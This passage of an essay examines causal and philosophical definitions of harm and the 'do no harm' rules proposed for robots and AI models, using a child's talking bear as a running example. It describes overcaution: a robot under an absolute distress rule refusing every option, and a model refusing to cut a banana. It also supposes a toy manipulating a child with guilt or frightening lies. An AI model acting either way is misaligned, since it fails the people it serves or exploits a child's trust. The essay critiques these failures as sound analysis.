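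In a more realistic test, Richens and colleagues used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. They calculated that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove that no goal that depends only on the robot's action, the context and the outcome, such as minimising crying, is safe in general. Under fairly weak conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a robot with such a goal choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains after the change. The goal leaves out whether the girl would have cried anyway. This is a good argument for counterfactual reasoning, but that requires a reliable causal model of a small child.

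### Choosing a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also use causal models, but they set a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They first define causation by contrast. Write X = x for what someone did, X = x′ for an alternative, O = o for the actual outcome and O = o′ for another outcome. Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
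- AC2: There is a set of other variables, W, such that if X had been x′ while everything in W kept its actual value, the outcome would have been o′, which differs from o. The set W can be empty.
- AC3: The cause has no superfluous parts, so no smaller piece of it would meet the first two conditions.

When W, the set of facts held fixed, is empty, AC2 is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have been different without the act. Holding some facts fixed matters in more unusual cases.

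For harm, they add a utility function u, which scores outcomes, and a default utility d. The act X = x harms someone if:

- H1: u(o) < d, so she ends up below the default.
- H2: For some alternative x′ and some outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

An act *strictly* harms her if it also meets H3, which requires u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing held fixed. H3 excludes acts that prevented something worse.

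When the parents shut the bear in the cupboard, they meet H2, because she would have had 0.9 instead of 0.6 if they had left it alone. Whether they meet H1 depends on d. If she could expect to keep the bear, d is 0.9 and the parents harmed her. If d is 0.5, the level of a child who never had a bear, they didn't harm her.

The result also depends on whose utility u represents. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's, but they suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's utility might be more suitable. Parents who think the bear is dangerous might give keeping it a score of 0.4, in which case putting it in the cupboard counts as an improvement.

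The same three researchers extended their definition to measure the amount of harm in a second paper, which they expanded in 2026. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the harm of doing x rather than x′ is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), provided that the act caused the outcome. The total harm is the largest such figure across all the alternatives. Because of the "min", failing to do the impossible doesn't count as harm. In their example, a diner owes a customary $20 tip but has only $5 in cash. She does the waiter no harm if she leaves all $5, but $4 of harm if she leaves only $1.

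With the invented scores, the three approaches give these results for the bear in the cupboard:

| Baseline | Plain counterfactual account | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the bear (0.9) | Harm, if she would otherwise have kept it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| She gets a gradual goodbye (0.7) | Harm, if her parents would otherwise have done this | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| She never has a bear (0.5) | No harm, judging the gift and the removal together | 0 | 0 |

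The girl cries just as much in every row. In the last row, the parents count as not having harmed her only because she had already enjoyed the bear for six months.

The right baseline may depend on the situation. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a forthcoming paper, argues that the counterfactual account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion. On its view, situations raise questions about what is good for a person, and only some of the available acts are relevant to those questions. This fits the bear quite well. On Monday the parents are deciding whether to keep it, so keeping it is the relevant alternative. For a parent deciding whether to buy one, the relevant alternative is never having it. The two baselines no longer conflict because they answer different questions, but a court dealing with the company's shutdown would still have to decide which question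 it was answering.

### Many possible outcomes and many children

The simplest way to combine possible harms under uncertainty is to multiply each by its probability and add up the results, but the choice of default can still reverse the decision. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing between a drug that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, and surgery that cures the patient completely but has a small probability p of being fatal. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm, p compared with 0.5 for the drug. If the patient has got used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug has the lower expected harm, zero compared with 0.5p for surgery.

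They also account for people giving small probabilities more or less weight than their actual size. Their weighted formula adds up w(Pr(c)) × QH(c) over the possible contexts c, where Pr(c) is the probability of a context, QH(c) is the amount of harm in it, and w is a function that raises or lowers the probability. In one of their examples, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, but most people would rather drive faster. Setting w to zero for such small risks reproduces that preference but doesn't justify it. A toy company could do the same to dismiss a rare but terrible reaction to a shutdown, and the authors concede that policymakers must weigh how people do behave against how they should.

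To measure harm to many people, they add up the individual harms, then add a penalty, α, if the average harm in some group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than a margin, β. Someone must list the groups beforehand. Suppose a shutdown harms 9,900 children by 0.02 each and another 100, who have hardly any other company, by 0.5 each. The total is 248, of which the lonely children account for only 50. But their average harm is 0.5, compared with about 0.025 overall, so with a margin of 0.2 the penalty applies. Richens and colleagues only add up the individual harms, so their total wouldn't show how much worse the shutdown is for the lonely children.

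Finally, Beckers and colleagues let the default be a range, with harm below it and benefit above it. Their example is a child's birthday present. If guests normally spend between $15 and $20, a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child, and a cheaper one harms her. This seems wrong, because frustrating a normal expectation need not be harmful. A $10 present might disappoint a five-year-old, but it is unlikely to set back any interest of hers.

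### The robot that does not look for the rabbit

The girl has lost her rabbit behind the sofa, and the bear stays silent although it could tell her where to look. She would have been better off if it had spoken, so on the plain counterfactual account its silence harmed her. In a standard example from this debate, the same reasoning implies that Batman harms Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

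Some defenders of the account accept the result and give harm a smaller role in ethics. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the most elaborate defence of this kind, by the philosopher Neil Feit, fails. Accepting the result would also make a rule against harm awkward for a robot, since the rule would forbid every failure to help.

Both formal approaches avoid the problem by choosing a suitable default. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action, so keeping them does no harm, but they would change the default if Alice worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid. Beckers and colleagues ask whether Robin was entitled to expect the clubs. Similarly, they say, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. So the bear's silence harms the girl if the maker sold it as a toy that finds lost things,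 but not if it is only meant to tell stories.

The default utility causes problems when somebody else is also to blame. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf club, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding the club. To count the robbery as harm, the default must be that nobody robs Bob. But Alice's decision also caused Bob to end up worse off than that default, so she counts as harming him too. In the nursery, an older brother hides the rabbit, and he would have left it alone if the bear had started talking. With a single default utility, we can't say the brother did harm without saying the bear did too. We can if each has a separate default action, because the brother departed from his default of leaving the rabbit alone, while the bear kept to its default of staying silent.

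Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but the brother and the bear act in the same context, so it would also have to vary with the agent. They fairly object that, with default actions, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody if the default is to leave patients untreated. Likewise, a robot whose default is silence can never do harm by staying silent, however desperate the child is. Neither approach determines what the bear owes the child, so someone has to decide that first.

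### The toy that would have broken anyway

At nine in the morning, the household robot throws away the girl's toy rabbit. Her mother was going to wash it at noon, which would have burst the old seams and ruined it, so the girl would have had no rabbit by bedtime either way. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. On the counterfactual account, the robot harmed the girl only by depriving her of a few hours of play. In the usual example of preemption, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to accept.

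Condition AC2 deals with this by letting us hold fixed the fact that the wash did not destroy the rabbit, which was already in the bin. With that fixed, if the robot had left the rabbit alone, the girl would still have had it at bedtime. The robot therefore caused the loss, and if the default is having the rabbit, the robot harmed her. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring harm along selected causal paths. They ignore the path from the robot's action to the wash and count only the action's direct effect on the girl.

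Each side thinks the other's approach allows too much freedom. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can tailor the result, and they want a principled way of choosing. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer makes no attempt, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

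Another suggestion, made in Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, is to compare an act with doing nothing. This is most appealing when the robot itself would have caused the loss another way. If it bins the rabbit but would otherwise have sucked it into its vacuum cleaner, the girl is still worse off than if it had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. If the robot hums while it bins the rabbit, the girl is worse off than if it had done nothing, so the account seems to imply that the humming harmed her.

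The bear's case is closer to preemption than it looks. Suppose the bear would have frightened the girl badly if it had stayed, and her year would have scored 0.2. On the counterfactual account, the parents benefited her. The causal definition lets us hold fixed that the bear never frightened her, in which case leaving it with her would have given her 0.9. With d at 0.9, the parents harmed her, but not strictly, since H3 fails. Beckers and colleagues say that people in this position can argue that they were justified in causing harm. This seems the better description, because she did lose something and the parents were right to take the bear away.

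### Should we stop talking about harm?

In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with less problematic concepts. The counterexamples seemed to him to refute the counterfactual account, and no rival had become widely accepted. Alastair Norcross similarly thinks that, fundamentally, no acts really harm, though people may keep using the word if they interpret it in the right way. *Some acts really harm* defends the standard account against Norcross's critique.

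On Bradley's proposal, one could describe the girl's case without the word "harm". She slept badly, her parents had good reasons, and a gradual goodbye would have been kinder. That description seems complete, but a problem arises when a law or a robot's rule uses the word. Beckers and colleagues point out that the European Commission's proposal for an AI act mentioned harm more than 25 times. They also argue that people can get by with an informal understanding of harm, but autonomous systems lack one and need a definition.

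They answer that many of the counterexamples are old puzzles about causation, which causal models already handle. The remaining disagreements are about defaults, and they consider it an advantage that their definition makes these explicit. Richens and colleagues agree that harm has no single correct baseline, just as nobody can say whether a treatment is effective without saying compared with what. The reply is convincing about preemption, on which the two teams mostly agree. But accepting more than one baseline concedes much of Bradley's point, because two people can use the same formula, agree on every fact about the girl, and still disagree about whether anyone harmed her.

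A newer objection is that these accounts fail in most ordinary cases as well as the strange ones. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues this in a paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He says it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski raise a similar worry from physics in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022). If physical processes are chancy, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of almost any event for a person could range from terrible to wonderful. This seems plausible with a child. If she had kept the bear, she might have loved it for years or soon given it up for a skateboard.

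Causal models can partly account for this objection by replacing "would have been better off" with a probability. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, go further and allow outcomes to remain random even when the model includes every cause. They study a medical rule that uses the same λ and allows treatment only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so data usually give only a range for each probability.

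In the worked example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Based on the trial alone, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. Observational data lower the maximum to 16%. If treatment never reduces any type of patient's chance of recovery, the maximum falls to 11.5%. With λ = 2, the rule permits treatment only if the probability of harm is below 14%, which only the last assumption guarantees. An equally strong assumption about bears would be hard to defend, since some children might well be better off without a bear.

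*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends both the causal and the counterfactual definitions of harm to what an AI expects, based on its internal model of the world. The causal version starts with a case in which a baseline decision turned out to be harmless, then measures the outcome that the AI's model predicts for a different decision. Under this definition, a household robot could expect to do no harm by throwing away a toy rabbit if its model of children left out how they feel about such toys. Somebody must also choose the baseline decision, and Watson and Beckers expressly set aside the dispute over whether withholding treatment is the right default. Better estimates would help the girl's parents judge how likely she is to grieve, but they would still have to decide whether to compare her with a child who kept her bear or one who never had it.

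## What happens to a "do no harm" rule when emotional harm counts?

Suppose the girl's family has settled on a baseline and agrees that hurting her feelings can harm her. The household robot still needs instructions, and the simplest is never to harm anyone. If harm means only injury, the robot can nearly always obey, because it can avoid injuring people by standing still. The rule becomes harder to obey when any distress counts as harm, as it did for Herbie in "Liar!".

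### If every hurt is a harm

When emotional harm counts, a robot looking after a girl for one evening can break a "do no harm" rule whatever it does. If it sends her to bed at half past seven, she bursts into tears, but if it lets her stay up, she will be tired and tearful in the morning. If she asks for a sweet, refusing upsets her, and giving her one upsets her older brother, who isn't allowed any. If she asks whether her cloth rabbit, which went out with the rubbish, is coming back, a truthful "no" makes her sob, a "yes" makes her sob next week instead, and silence frightens her tonight.

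Each time, the robot lists everything it could do, finds that every option would distress someone sooner or later, and rules them all out. It can't fall back on the kindest option, because an absolute rule ignores degrees of harm and forbids saying no to her gently as well as screaming at her.

*Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* points out that, in one sense, a machine that never acts never acts wrongly, but such a machine could still break the First Law, which also forbids allowing harm through inaction. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, observe that this inaction clause tends to blur nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm, with beneficence, the duty to help. Once distress counts as harm, the clause obliges the robot to prevent every disappointment it can. When the girl plays snap with her brother, the robot would have a duty to keep each of them from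 losing, and it can't do both.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate rules for robots from pictures of everyday scenes. One rule is to "avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." Taken literally, this would stop a robot from putting a five-year-old to bed, because that could upset the child. A sensible reader would weigh distress against other considerations, but then the robot needs to know how to weigh them.

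### If no hurt is a harm

A designer could avoid these problems by counting only physical injuries. The robot could then send the girl to bed, refuse her the sweet and tell her the truth. But it could also get her upstairs by saying that something in the cellar eats children who stay up late, or tell her that her mother isn't coming back, as long as she wasn't physically hurt as a result. Under the same rule, a talking bear could keep her chatting by saying that it dies a little whenever she switches it off.

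Under a rule that counts only physical harm, Gloria Weston's grief would count as harm only once she lost weight. The designer might also ban threats and lies, which would be worth doing, but a robot can throw away a child's toy rabbit without doing either.

### Ignoring small hurts

The obvious fix is a harm threshold, a level of severity or duration below which a bad effect doesn't count. Hutler and colleagues rely on one when they say that a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe may inconvenience her for a moment, but not in a way that qualifies as a harm. An emotional threshold could work the same way. The robot would be allowed to cause tears over bedtime or a sweet, because they last a few minutes, but not to throw out the rabbit, because losing it might mean a fortnight of bad nights.

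The threshold works well for one-off upsets but badly for repeated ones. Suppose the robot snubs the girl thirty times a day, and each snub stings for a minute. No single snub reaches the threshold, though together they could make her miserable. If the robot instead adds up her distress over a year, the snubs count, but so does her distress at bedtime every night.

A threshold also permits pointless unkindness, as long as it is minor. The robot could hide the girl's plastic dinosaur for twenty minutes for no reason. It also has to predict, before it acts, whether a loss will exceed the threshold, and even afterwards it couldn't tell from how loudly she cried. A threshold also doesn't settle whether to tell her the truth about the rabbit, because telling her and lying to her could both lead to more than a bad evening.

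### Putting physical safety first

Another fix is to rank harms, so that the robot considers feelings only when nobody is at risk of physical harm. Adam Poulsen, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes something close to this for care robots. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls because the user values independence. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself. Built-in safety always overrides the robot's ethical decisions.

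Ranking physical harm strictly above emotional harm works when the girl is running about with scissors. The robot takes them away, and her screams don't affect the decision. But the same ranking means that no amount of emotional harm can outweigh even a tiny physical risk. If her toy rabbit has a loose button eye, she has a tiny chance of choking on it, so the robot throws the rabbit away without considering the month of grief that follows. A person would sew the button on more tightly, and so could a robot if it counted her grief as a reason to look for another solution.

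One could apply the ranking only to serious physical risks, but that would again require a threshold. Physical and emotional harm are also hard to separate. Poulsen himself says that psychological harm can "erupt into" physical harm, and a child who can't sleep without her rabbit is an example. Finally, ranking doesn't help when all the harms are emotional, as they usually will be with a talking bear, because it acts mostly by talking and can say almost anything.

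### Limiting what the robot is responsible for

Hutler and colleagues argue that a robot can't apply nonmaleficence until someone has specified its "sphere of responsibility", the harms it is responsible for avoiding or preventing. This sphere depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing accidents on the second floor, though it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can tell that one has happened. They suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object but may let a competent adult take risks. They use "robot responsibility" to mean only what the robot counts as causing, not that the robot is to blame.

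The inaction clause becomes manageable once the robot's responsibilities have limits. A tidying robot doesn't have to fix the girl's card games, and a storytelling bear doesn't have to find her rabbit. Limits are much harder to set for a companion robot, because cheering her up is its job. The maker sets them, and has a reason to set them widely when advertising the toy and narrowly when something goes wrong.

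Hutler and colleagues also say that failing to finish a task can count as causing harm. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows. By the same reasoning, a bear that has talked the girl to sleep every night for a year may harm her if it stops one night without warning, even though it wouldn't have harmed her by never starting.

They also offer a useful Partnership Principle, under which a person may share a task with an autonomous robot only if she knows or reasonably believes that the robot won't violate her own obligations in doing it. They defend this mainly for healthcare, and accept that it may not apply when little harm is possible. It seems to fit babysitting well. The girl's mother shouldn't terrify her into bed, so she shouldn't leave bedtime to a robot that would. But the mother isn't obliged to avoid ever upsetting her daughter,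 so an absolute rule against upsetting the girl would hold the robot to a standard that no parent meets or should try to meet.

### Recognising emotional harm

A robot can avoid only the harms it can recognise. Hutler and colleagues therefore propose a harm ontology, which is a machine-readable catalogue of kinds of harm and of the features of people and objects that give rise to them. One of them was developing it as a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states how two things are related. The robot would use it roughly as follows:

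- A computer vision system picks out the objects in a room and their attributes, such as a knife with a sharp edge.
- The graph links those attributes to hazards, such as cuts.
- The vision system also identifies the people in the room and their particular vulnerabilities.
- The graph links those vulnerabilities to the hazards, which shows who is in danger from what.

Danger therefore depends on more than the object itself. The rabbit fits this account because it is worthless to everyone except the girl. The catalogue would include emotional and financial harms, damage to dignity or reputation, and the loss of things that a culture values.

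A robot can recognise a sharp knife much more easily than it can recognise that a child loves a toy rabbit. Its camera shows only a grubby piece of cloth with one ear, which the robot could mistake for rubbish. The robot could learn about the attachment from the child's parents. Otherwise it would have to watch her for weeks to learn what she takes to bed and what she asks for when she is upset. A robot that is careful about a child's feelings may therefore need to know a good deal about her private life.

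Once the robot has found the possible harms, it must decide which of them matter in the situation. Hutler and colleagues call this moral-scene assessment, or "moral vision". In their example, a surgical robot must recognise that an incision is an acceptable part of the operation but nicking an artery is not. The robot must also be able to identify when to hand a decision to a human, and ideally explain what harm it was trying to avoid. The team was still developing this technology in 2023 and the paper contains no tests of it, so the paper is best read as a plan.

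### A beloved robot that has to say no

Hutler and colleagues make a stronger claim about robots that people become attached to. In general, they say, such robots "must not act in ways that provoke emotional distress" in the people attached to them. They cite research in which elderly patients grew as attached to robotic pets such as AIBO as to real animals.

Suppose the girl wants to take the bear into the bath. It has a battery and isn't waterproof, so it has to say no. It also has to say no when she wants it to keep talking at midnight. Then she tells it that an older child has been hurting her and asks it to promise not to tell anyone. It ought to refuse, even though she will feel betrayed. All these refusals hurt more coming from a friend. On a literal reading of the claim, a robot she has never met could refuse her things that her own bear could not, and the more she loved the bear,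 the less it could refuse. She would also soon learn that she could get her way by crying.

A comforting lie is no better. If she asks whether the bear loves her, "yes" would avoid distress, but Hutler and colleagues also want robots to avoid inadvertently manipulating people's emotions. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who also contributed to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, think it is wrong to deliberately fool vulnerable people, including the very young, into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. So the bear should answer honestly and as kindly as possible, even though the answer may upset her.

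The surgical example suggests a better version of the claim: a robot that a child loves should avoid *needless* distress, and should take more care over how it refuses her, because she minds more. Refusing to get into the bath hurts her as part of doing the job properly, like the surgeon's incision, while mocking her for asking is more like nicking an artery. This version seems right and is probably close to what Hutler and colleagues meant by "in general". But the robot can't tell which distress is needless without comparing the hurt with the reason for causing it.

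### The child and the speeding car

The Andersons make the same point about physical harm with the example of a robot that pushes a child over to keep the child from running in front of a speeding car. They say the push might be correct even though it hurts the child, because ethics requires taking the best available action, not only avoiding harm.

Most of the rules so far handle this case badly. A flat ban on causing harm forbids the push and lets the robot stand and watch. The First Law, read literally, forbids both pushing and watching. Ranking physical harm first doesn't help, since a graze and a collision are both physical. A threshold gives the right answer if a graze falls below it. It gives the wrong answer if the robot has to push hard enough to break the child's wrist, because a broken wrist is obviously a harm and the robot should still push.

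The Andersons' solution is to treat "do no harm" as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The idea comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists the seven duties Ross suggested: to keep our promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm, and develop our own abilities. Avoiding harm generally outweighs doing good, which explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. The child in the street is an easier case, because the child who is grazed also escapes the car.

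Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, explain a similar rescue without weighing anything. In their example, you intend to cross the road as soon as no cars are coming, but a car is coming and you haven't heard my warning, so I drag you out of its way. They argue that I haven't interfered with your plan, because you planned to cross only if the road was clear. This neatly explains why the rescue respects the person, and it may work for a child who has learned to look both ways. It doesn't help with the sweet, because the girl plans to eat it now, whether or not it spoils her dinner.

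Prima facie duties help with both the sweet and bedtime. The robot has a real reason not to make the child cry and a stronger reason to make sure she sleeps. It can therefore put her to bed and still count her crying as a harm, which gives it a reason to read her a story first. But the theory gives no method for deciding which duty is stronger. Ross left that to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by claiming that the duty supporting it was the more important one. A robot needs someone to supply the weights, and the same researchers built two programs that try to do so.

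### JEREMY adds up pleasure

The first program, JEREMY, takes its name from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. The user enters each possible action and each person it affects. For each person, the user picks an amount of pleasure and a likelihood:

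- The amount is 2 for very pleasurable, 1 for somewhat pleasurable, 0 for neither, −1 for somewhat displeasurable and −2 for very displeasurable.
- The likelihood is 0.8 for very likely, 0.5 for somewhat likely and 0.2 for not very likely.

JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total. If two actions tie for first, it treats them as equally correct.

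Suppose the girl's parents use it to decide whether to take away the talking bear, which records her. The inputs are invented. She would very likely love keeping the bear and very likely be miserable without it. Her mother is somewhat worried about the recordings, and her father would be too if he thought about them more often.

| Person | Keep the bear | Take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
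| Mother | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Father | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Total | 0.3 | −0.3 |

JEREMY recommends keeping the bear, by a margin of 0.6. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Keep | Take away | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the bear makes the girl somewhat unhappy (−1), not very | 0.3 | 0.5 | Take it away |
| Her misery is only somewhat likely (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |
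| She only somewhat enjoys the bear (1) | −0.5 | −0.3 | Take it away |
| The recordings make her mother very unhappy (−2) | −0.5 | −0.3 | Take it away |
| The recordings make her father very unhappy (−2) | −0.2 | −0.3 | Keep it |
| Her father's worry is very likely (0.8) | 0 | −0.3 | Keep it |

Changing a person's amount by one step changes the total by that person's likelihood. For the girl or her mother, that is 0.8, which is more than the margin and so enough to reverse the recommendation. For her father, it is 0.5, which is not enough. The parents could easily disagree by one step about how upset their daughter would be, and JEREMY's answer would then depend on which parent entered the amount.

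Another version of the formula also multiplies each product by duration, for example in days. Suppose the girl's enjoyment, her parents' worry and their relief would each last 180 days, but her grief only a week. Keeping the bear scores 0.3 × 180 = 54. Taking it away scores 1.3 × 180 for the parents' relief, minus 1.6 × 7 for her grief, or about 223. The formula now recommends taking the bear away, although the estimated strength and likelihood of each feeling are unchanged. Keeping the bear would score higher again only if she grieved for 113 days or more. This version improves on the shorter formula, which gives equally intense distress the same weight whether it lasts an evening or a winter.

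Unlike the absolute rule, JEREMY can always choose an action, and the girl's distress affects the result without deciding it alone. But JEREMY counts only what people feel. If the parents never found out about the recordings, all their entries would be 0, and keeping the bear would come out ahead by 3.2 instead of 0.6. A toymaker could therefore strengthen the case for its product by hiding what the product does.

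In JEREMY, enough small pleasures can also outweigh one person's misery. Suppose the household robot could hide the girl's rabbit as a joke. She would very likely be very unhappy, which scores −1.6, but four visiting relatives would each be somewhat likely to find it somewhat funny, which scores 2 in total. The sum is 0.4, compared with 0 for leaving the rabbit alone, so JEREMY recommends the joke. Anderson and colleagues say that most ethicists reject hedonistic act utilitarianism for this sort of reason, since it can violate one person's rights for the sake of a greater total. They continued to score how much is at stake but stopped combining the scores into a single sum.

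### MedEthEx learns from ethicists

Their second program, MedEthEx, scores duties instead of pleasures. It deals with one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a healthcare worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (the greatest satisfaction). Only some autonomy scores can occur in this dilemma, which leaves 18 possible cases.

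Nobody told the program how much each duty weighs. It learned from four cases in which the researchers took ethicists to agree on the answer:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept his decision.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too, since so little is at stake.
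- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The worker should try again.
- A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor thinks that he is refusing because he is depressed, and should try again.

The program also saw each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. It then searched for conditions that fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, using a technique called inductive logic programming. To compare two actions, it subtracts the second action's score from the first's for each duty. The first action prevails if at least one of these conditions holds:

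- The difference for autonomy is at least 3.
- The differences are at least −1 for nonmaleficence, −3 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy.
- The differences are at least 1 for nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy.
- The differences are at least 3 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy.

Under the rule, the worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The rule also covers the other 14 cases. It is consistent with Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help, since a smaller violation of nonmaleficence than of beneficence is enough to justify a challenge.

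The facial growth case is the most relevant here because the harm is mostly social and emotional. The researchers scored it as 0 for nonmaleficence and put everything at stake under beneficence, so the patient's loneliness counted as a lack of benefit rather than a harm. The researchers chose this scoring, and the program could not check it.

The same choice determines whether the girl keeps the bear. If she refuses to hand it over, her parents can either insist or give in. MedEthEx was never meant for five-year-olds, but her decision is at least partly like the patients' decisions that weren't fully autonomous, because she doesn't understand the recordings. Insisting therefore scores −1 for autonomy and giving in scores 1. We can leave beneficence at 0 for both.

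If the parents count only the harm the recordings might do, insisting scores 1 for nonmaleficence and giving in scores −1. The differences are 2 for nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy, which meets the third condition, so they should take the bear. If they also count her grief and think it cancels out the benefit of stopping the recordings, both actions score 0 for nonmaleficence. Insisting then meets none of the conditions, while giving in meets the second, so she keeps the bear. The learned rule is the same in both calculations, and the parents have to decide whether emotional harm counts before they enter any numbers.

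Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, extend the approach to autonomous machines in general. They propose guiding the machines by explicit principles that a consensus of ethicists determines, and they expect such a consensus in many of the areas concerned. Consensus is quite believable on medical refusals, which ethicists have discussed for decades, but doubtful on a child's grief over a toy, given how little philosophers agree on what harm is.

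Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions are a good foundation. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details change people's intuitions, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better. They acknowledge that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists follow their own moral advice. They also object to the scores. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. It is hard to see why the weight of her autonomy should depend on the number of shareholders. A toy company that adds up the savings from a sudden shutdown and compares them with each child's grief would face the same objection.

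When ethicists disagree, the Andersons would rather leave the decision to a human. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice, and this is certainly true when a bear stays silent while a child cries. They prefer rules that a machine can derive from the reasons for an action. One test is whether those reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test because, if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies.

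By this test, the bear shouldn't say that the rabbit is coming back merely because the lie is convenient. The bear can decide this without measuring anyone's distress, which makes the test attractive when the true answer hurts. However, parents have told children about the Easter Bunny for generations, and small children still believe in him.

### Rules in plain English

Programs like MedEthEx need people to turn a situation into numbers, while language models can work from a description in words. Sermanet and colleagues quote a roboticist's complaint from 2009 that nobody could program Asimov's laws because they are in English. By 2025 a designer could put the laws in the instructions to the model that controls the robot.

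Sermanet and colleagues also had a model repair its own rules by repeatedly imagining a situation in which a rule gave a bad result and writing an amendment to deal with it. Amending the First Law this way added the idea of minimising harm, so that a robot could perform life-saving surgery even though surgery injures the patient. The same amendment would let a robot put a child to bed even if this upset the child. But a rule to minimise harm requires the robot to compare harms without specifying how bad each one is, so the model has to weigh them using whatever it learned in training.

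The amended laws did slightly worse than the originals. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, whether various instructions broke a given set of rules, and compared its answers with people's judgments of which instructions were undesirable. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time with Asimov's original laws, and between 81.5% and 83.3% of the time with the amended versions. This suggests that a rule can sound more sensible without leading to more sensible decisions, though amendments did improve some other sets of rules.

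In a live demonstration, the model also objected to cutting up a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item. It could misapply a rule about distress in a similar way, perhaps by refusing to tell a child that it is bedtime.

These tests reveal little about emotional harm. Many of the questions came from hospital injury reports, and one of the paper's examples of common sense is that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, which is good advice whether or not a child loves the toy. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of child safety in language models, includes categories for sexual content, self-harm and health. A model could do well on all of these and still cheerfully tell the girl that her rabbit is in a landfill.

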